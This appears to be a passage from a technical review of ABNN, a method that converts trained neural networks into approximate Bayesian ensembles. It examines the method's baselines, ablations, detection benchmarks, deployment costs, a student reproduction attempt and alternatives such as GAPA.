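The calibration gain on ResNet-50 depends on which single model ABNN is compared with. In a supplementary table, Franchi and colleagues report an ECE of 0.83 for the single model on CIFAR-10, far below the 3.1 in the main paper. ABNN's ECE in that table is 0.85, so conversion does not improve calibration there. Nor does it on CIFAR-100, where the single model's ECE is 5.34 and ABNN's is 5.47.

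Detection still improves in the supplementary table, where FPR95 falls from 18.43 to 15.11 on CIFAR-10 and from 52.04 to 50.12 on CIFAR-100. The 3.3-point gain on CIFAR-10 is only slightly larger than the 2.7-point standard deviation between separately trained single models. Averaging over several runs would make the comparison more reliable, but the researchers don't say whether they did so for this table.

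Franchi and colleagues do not explain why the baselines differ. Random variation can't account for the difference in ECE, since the standard deviation of ECE between training runs is at most about 0.02 points. The problem is clearer in the December version, where they compared the same ABNN result, an ECE of about 0.85, with a single model at 3.1 in the main table and one at 0.83 in the supplement. In that version, the whole calibration gain on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 therefore came from the choice of baseline. We can't say the same of the CVPR version's main table, because it has new ABNN figures.

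For CVPR, the researchers raised the noise multiplier $\alpha$ on CIFAR from 0.01 to 0.1, reduced the number of copies from four to three, and changed the length of fine-tuning. FPR95 worsened slightly in all four CIFAR settings, most for WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where it rose from 12.6 to 16.3. Accuracy in that setting recovered from 93.7% to 95.3%. The deep-ensemble figures stayed the same even though the stated ensemble size also fell from four to three.

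The result for LP-BNN, Franchi's earlier method, changed far more. It had the best FPR95 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the December version, at 10.3, but the figure is 54.9 in the CVPR version. The paper does not explain this change either. Several supplementary tables, including the one with the better-calibrated baseline and the ablation below, still contain ABNN results from the December version.

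### What causes the gains?

An ablation removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. Franchi and colleagues tested ABNN with and without the random prior and multiple copies. The effects on detection were largest for WideResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Random prior | Multiple copies | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80.5 | 5.6 | 72.6 | 62.2 |
| Yes | No | 79.6 | 5.5 | 74.9 | 55.8 |
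| No | Yes | 80.4 | 5.5 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 78.2 | 5.9 | 79.7 | 49.0 |

Together, the random prior and multiple copies reduce FPR95 by 13.2 points, but they also reduce accuracy by 2.3 points and don't improve calibration. They help less on ResNet-50, where FPR95 falls from 17.3 to 15.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 50.4 to 49.0 on CIFAR-100.

If the starting network was the single model in the main table, the row without either component shows that converting and fine-tuning one copy cut ECE from 15.6 to 5.6 and FPR95 from 80.1 to 62.2. That is nearly all of the calibration gain and more than half of the detection gain. The random prior is meant to make copies differ, but it also lowers FPR95 in all four CIFAR settings when there is only one copy, so something other than diversity must contribute to its effect.

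Adding noise without fine-tuning didn't improve out-of-distribution detection. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 18.4 to 18.6 at a noise level of 0.01 and to 20.9 at 0.1. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 52.0 to 52.5 and 64.4 at the same noise levels. The researchers conclude that the brief fine-tuning is important.

The paper does not report a control that fine-tunes without noise, so we can't tell whether the noise contributes anything or whether training the normalization layers for a few extra epochs would do just as well. The December results make the second possibility plausible, because they used noise of 0.01, which hardly affects an ordinary network.

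The fine-tuning may need a carefully chosen learning rate. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 15.1 at the chosen rate but between 18.2 and 22.0 at six others, and five of those six were worse than the single model reported in the supplement. Franchi and colleagues call the variations minimal, which is true of accuracy but not of FPR95. However, the comparison may be unfair, because the figures at the chosen rate match those of the full method, while the results at the other rates may come from only one copy of the network.

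### A change of training recipe

Another possible cause is the difference between the original training and the fine-tuning. According to the supplement, the original WideResNet for CIFAR-100 was trained with mixup, which blends two images and their labels, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. The settings for ABNN's fine-tuning list only horizontal flips.

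All three techniques discourage high confidence, so the original network may have been underconfident. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) found that training the same WideResNet on CIFAR with Mixup made it underconfident, and that an ensemble of such networks was even more underconfident. Strong label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles. Averaging generally lowers confidence while raising accuracy, which improves calibration if the networks are overconfident but worsens it if they are underconfident.

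The ABNN paper's deep ensemble fits this pattern. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 is 22.9, compared with 15.6 for the single WideResNet. Because the ensemble's accuracy is 82.5%, overconfidence can account for at most 17.5 points of its ECE, so it must be underconfident on many images.

ABNN also averages predictions, which should worsen an underconfident network's calibration, but its ECE is only 3.4. This is most likely because five epochs on ordinary images with ordinary labels restored the network's confidence. Fine-tuning without noise would test this inference. The recipe can't explain the results for ResNet-50, which used only flips throughout, but there the calibration gain disappears when ABNN is compared with the supplement's baseline.

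MCBN's result is harder to explain this way, because its ECE is just 1.4 without any fine-tuning. Its fresh batches of unblended training images may raise confidence, or the researchers may have applied it to a different network. They added MCBN to the table after December and left the single-model figures unchanged.

### Comparison with specialised detectors

Someone who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar images can keep the trained network and change how the detection score is calculated. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the maximum softmax score had an average AUC of 85.2% on three sets of unfamiliar images, including Textures. Temperature scaling raised this to 87.6%. ReAct and ASH, which reshape the network's activations before calculating a score, reached 93.7% and 95.7%.

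ABNN raises ResNet-50's AUC by only 1.1 points, from 80.9% to 82.0%. The tests aren't identical, since Zhang and colleagues used a different ResNet-50 and averaged over three datasets, but the difference in gains is large enough to take seriously. Still, no detector is best on every test. On CIFAR-10, ASH's average AUC on dissimilar images was 78.5%, compared with 90.7% for the maximum softmax score. One could also combine ABNN with a better score, but Franchi and colleagues do not try this.

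Textures is a fairly easy test, which makes ABNN's results on it less impressive. Newer detectors do even better on it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 95.8% for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 96.7% on the full ImageNet with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. But CLIP's result falls to 84.2% on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images that are harder to detect. On another difficult benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the best of 21 detectors has an FPR95 of 64.4%.

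Some high scores for specialised detectors are misleading. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) studied detectors fitted with the help of unfamiliar images and found that one had partly learned to recognise the test dataset. On ImageNet, its average AUC was 98.9% when it had seen other images from that dataset, but 91.7% when the dataset was entirely new to it. ABNN's detector avoids this problem because it uses no unfamiliar images for fitting. But Lee and Kang's reference score, which has no adjustable constants and averaged 89.1% across 11 ImageNet networks, also avoids it. They also found no inflated scores when researchers tuned a single constant on a separate validation dataset.

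### Is softmax the right score?

A more fundamental objection applies to ABNN and many of its rivals. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a softmax score measures uncertainty about which known label fits an image, whereas detection requires knowing whether the image comes from a different distribution. A classifier may be unsure how to label an ordinary photograph because it contains several objects, yet a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog because it shares features that distinguish dogs from cats.

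They support this with tests on networks trained on ImageNet. Softmax-based scores distinguished ImageNet photographs that fit several labels from images of unfamiliar classes with an AUC of only about 60%. On the "striped" images in Textures, the dataset that Franchi and colleagues use, the methods did about as well as guessing.

Li and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods don't solve out-of-distribution detection, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, even though unfamiliar objects can still appear. In one experiment, they applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

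ABNN avoids this particular problem only because its fixed noise level departs from Bayesian inference. Its averaged softmax score still measures uncertainty about labels.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a later paper on flawed benchmarks, supports the objection. It adds that some failures are easier to fix. One benchmark had included a class from the training set among the unfamiliar images, and correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911.

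Despite this objection, softmax scores work reasonably well on many benchmarks, because label uncertainty and unfamiliarity often go together. The objection doesn't affect calibration, which concerns whether the chosen label is correct, so uncertainty about labels is the right thing to measure there.

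## Can ABNN be added to a model already in use?

Converting a network takes little training, but the operator needs labelled images and the network's weights, and every later prediction takes several times as much computation as before.

### What an operator needs

The network must have normalization layers that the operator can edit. This rules out models available only as an online service. Fine-tuning also requires labelled images. In most of their experiments, Franchi and colleagues reuse the images they trained the network on. Someone who has bought a network trained on private data can't do that. They could use their own labelled images instead, but the fine-tuning would then also adapt the network to new data.

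The closest experiment to this situation is in the supplement. Franchi and colleagues started with a ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 for 10,000 steps, once with ordinary layers and once as a single ABNN copy. Accuracy was almost the same (92.0% and 91.9%). ABNN was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 1.4 instead of 4.4, but worse at detecting unfamiliar images, with an FPR95 of 33.9 instead of 28.1.

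The operator must also choose the settings for fine-tuning, which differ greatly between the paper's experiments:

| Network and dataset | Epochs | Learning rate | Noise multiplier α | Random prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and WideResNet, CIFAR | 5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 0.0044 | 0.01 | 8 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.00000733 | 0.0004 | 2 |
| DeepLabv3+, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not given |
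| DeepLabv3+, MUAD | 6 | 0.044 | 0.01 | not given |

A quarter of an epoch on ImageNet is still about 300,000 images for each copy. Franchi and colleagues call the learning rate ABNN's only hyperparameter (a setting the user must choose). But the noise multiplier varies by a factor of 250 in this table, and they don't explain how they chose it or say what share of the classes the random prior should emphasise. Someone with a different network would have to find these values by trial and error, using a separate set of labelled images and, for detection, some unfamiliar ones.

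### Why the converted model needs new tests

Conversion changes the network's predictions, so earlier test results no longer apply. If the new network corrects 100 old mistakes and makes 100 new ones, its accuracy stays the same, but the new mistakes may be more serious. The random prior makes it especially important to check each class separately.

Any rule based on confidence also needs checking. For example, a system might send an image to a person whenever its confidence is below 0.8. If averaging lowers the network's confidence, the system will send more images at the same threshold, and staff may not have time to review them.

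Because of the noise, an image near the boundary between two classes may get different labels on different occasions. An operator who needs repeatable answers could draw the noise once and reuse it for every image. With three copies and three draws for each, ABNN would then be a fixed ensemble of nine networks.

Repeating the conversion should at least give similar results. When Franchi and colleagues converted the same ResNet-50 several times on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.07 points for accuracy and 0.66 points for FPR95, compared with 0.36 and 2.74 for networks trained separately from scratch. In the main paper, they describe ABNN as less stable than an ordinary network, with a standard deviation five times as large. In the supplement, only ECE shows a difference of roughly that size, and its standard deviation is still only about 0.1 points.

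### Training, storage and prediction costs

ABNN needs little training time and storage, but running it takes a lot of compute. The training times below come from the CVPR paper, and the parameter counts come from the December 2023 version, in which Franchi and colleagues used four copies.

| Cost | Single model | ABNN | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time, ResNet-50 (hours) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
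| Total training time, WideResNet (hours) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 16.6 |
| Extra parameters, ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (millions) | 0 | 0.16 | 70.56 |
| Passes through a network for each image | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The ensemble's 6.8 hours is four times the time for a single model, but the ensemble in the CVPR paper has three members, which would take 5.1 hours. An operator who already has one trained network needs only two more, which would take 3.4 hours, while ABNN would take about 0.3 hours. That is still a large saving, but it shrinks if the operator has to search for good settings, since ten trial conversions would take about 3 hours.

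The saving in storage is more certain. The copies share all their weights except $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so three extra copies of ResNet-50 need about 0.6 megabytes at the usual four bytes per number, compared with 282 megabytes for three extra full networks. If fine-tuning also changes the means and standard deviations stored in batch normalization, each copy needs its own set, which would double ABNN's figure to about 1.2 megabytes.

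ABNN loses its advantage at prediction time. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, a single model can process 100 images a second, but nine passes in a row take 90 milliseconds, which allows only about 11 images a second. Running the passes in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. The passes can't share much work because the noise begins in the early layers. A last-layer method, by contrast, runs the compute-heavy early layers once and repeats only the final step.

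Franchi and colleagues say in their CVPR slides that ABNN has a small computational overhead. This is true of training, which happens once, but not of prediction, which a busy system may repeat millions of times.

The easiest way to reduce the number of passes is to lower $L$, the number of noise samples per copy, from three to one. This cuts the passes from nine to three, the same as for a three-member ensemble, and should do little harm because $L$ has little effect on the results. Extra copies seem more useful than extra noise samples. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of copies, $M$, from three to four lowered ECE from 1.19 to 0.86 and FPR95 from 17.05 to 16.08. A fifth copy lowered them only slightly further, to 0.73 and 16.01. Five copies with one noise sample each would need five passes and would probably work better than three copies with three samples each.

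### An attempt to reproduce ABNN

In *MakeMe-BNN* (2024), two students, Abtin Mogharabin and Abduallah Damash, tried to reproduce the paper for CENG502, a university course whose projects covered papers without an available implementation. They implemented the Bayesian normalization layer and the loss themselves, then tested them on CIFAR and two of the street-scene datasets.

Franchi and co-authors had trouble writing one layer that could replace all three kinds of normalization, since layer normalization has no stored mean and variance to copy. So they copied only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the new layer and discarded the statistics stored in batch normalization. Accuracy then fell by 20 to 30%. They couldn't fix the problem, so they let some of the other weights change and trained most of the networks for another 50 to 100 epochs.

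Discarding the statistics can badly damage a network. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. An incoming signal of 6 becomes (6 − 4) / 2 = 1. If the new layer starts with the common defaults of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the signal stays at 6. The next layer then receives a signal far from those it was trained on, even though $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are correct.

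The noise may also have contributed. Mogharabin and Damash give the main paper's formula, without $\alpha$. If their code also leaves it out, their noise was ten times as strong as in the CVPR experiments on CIFAR.

Their final results on CIFAR, in percent, were less accurate than those in the December version of the paper, but had similar FPR95 scores:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy: paper | Accuracy: students | FPR95: paper | FPR95: students |
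|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.9 | 63.0 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.4 | 75.2 | 57.7 | 57.7 |

The lower accuracy isn't good evidence that ABNN failed, because the students' ResNet-50 was only about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 before conversion, and they changed both the method and the length of training. The FPR95 scores don't show whether conversion helped, because Mogharabin and Damash don't report this measure for the original networks. Their street-scene results are also odd, since FPR95 is within 0.1 points of the paper's figure on both datasets, but AUC is 9 points lower on StreetHazards and 13 points lower on BDD-Anomaly.

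The attempt does show how easily someone can go wrong when implementing ABNN from the paper. A safer approach is to keep the old normalization layer and add the noise to its output. If $N(h)$ is the output of the old layer, then

$$\text{BNL}(h) = \bigl(N(h) - \beta\bigr)(1 + \alpha\epsilon) + \beta$$

This is the same calculation as in the paper, but it works for every kind of normalization and leaves the stored statistics in place. It also allows a simple test. With $\alpha = 0$ and no fine-tuning, the converted network should give exactly the same predictions as the original. If it doesn't, the conversion has a mistake that more training would only hide.

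Official code would help, but it isn't clear how much exists. In the CVPR paper, Franchi and colleagues say their configuration files and supplementary scripts are on GitHub. Their laboratory, ENSTA U2IS AI, also lists a public ABNN repository there, but GitHub labels it as HTML, the language of web pages, so it may be a project website.

### What existing software offers

Franchi and Laurent also help develop TorchUncertainty, an open-source library of uncertainty methods, which they used to train the networks in the ABNN paper. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) lists the library's methods, which include two of Franchi's earlier ones, LP-BNN and Packed-Ensembles, but not ABNN. ABNN is also missing from the *API Reference*, which lists the library's components. Lafage and colleagues say that maintenance work limits how many methods they can include, so ABNN's absence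 doesn't mean that the developers have lost confidence in it. An operator who wants ABNN will probably have to write some of the code, whereas the library already has MCBN, the Laplace approximation, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling.

The benchmarks that Lafage and colleagues ran with the library suggest measuring the original network before trying to improve it. Their ViT had an ECE of about 1% on ImageNet, if their figures are fractions despite the percent sign in the heading. Temperature scaling therefore had almost nothing to correct, and the same would be true of ABNN. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a deep ensemble of three such networks from about 3% to 1%, but the ensemble's average FPR95 on dissimilar images rose from 33.1 to 35.7.

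Other post-hoc methods did more damage. Test-time augmentation, which averages predictions for several altered versions of an image, cut the ViT's accuracy from 80.7% to 75.1% and raised its ECE to about 24%. On MUAD's street scenes, Monte Carlo dropout improved FPR95 from 57.2 to 49.3 but worsened mIoU from 71.6 to 68.8 and ECE from 0.5 to 1.5.

Lafage and colleagues also report a measure closer to what many operators need, the share of images a network can handle alone if at most 5% of its answers may be wrong and the least confident cases go to a person. The single ViT could handle 64.2% of the images, and the deep ensemble 67.6%. Franchi and colleagues don't report this measure for ABNN, but an operator could calculate it from ordinary labelled test images.

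### Methods that keep the original predictions

Some newer methods add an uncertainty estimate without changing the network's answers, so the operator doesn't need to retest its accuracy. *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ortega, Rodríguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean prediction and a variance at each input. The method fixes the mean to the trained network's output, so only the variance is new.

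Bergna and colleagues apply a similar idea inside the network in their method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA). They first run the training images through the network once and store the signals that reach selected layers, grouping similar signals to save memory. For a new image, they find the 50 nearest stored signals and calculate a variance that grows with the distance from them. With one stored signal at a distance $d$, and ignoring a small correction for numerical stability, the variance would be

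$$\sigma^2 = c^2\left(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

where $c^2$ is the largest possible variance and $\ell$ sets how quickly the variance grows. It is zero at the stored signal, 63% of the maximum at a distance of $\ell$, and 98% at $2\ell$. GAPA then calculates how this variance passes through the remaining layers, without drawing random samples.

GAPA has clear advantages over ABNN for someone with a model already in use. It needs training images but no labels, requires no fine-tuning, and makes each prediction in one pass. That pass takes longer than an ordinary one because the system must search for neighbours and solve a small set of equations. The operator also still needs access to the network's internal signals. GAPA can't correct the network's mistakes, whereas averaging several models sometimes improves accuracy. Rules based on confidence would still need new tests, since the added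 variance can change the confidence even when the predicted class stays the same.

Bergna and colleagues report that GAPA matches or beats strong post-hoc methods in calibration and out-of-distribution detection, but they don't list ABNN among their baselines for regression or classification. GAPA's ranking also depends on the measure. In a test of 11 methods on taxi data, it scored best on the probability given to the correct values but second-worst on CRPS, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the correct value. A direct comparison with ABNN would need to use the same trained network and measure the computation required for each prediction.
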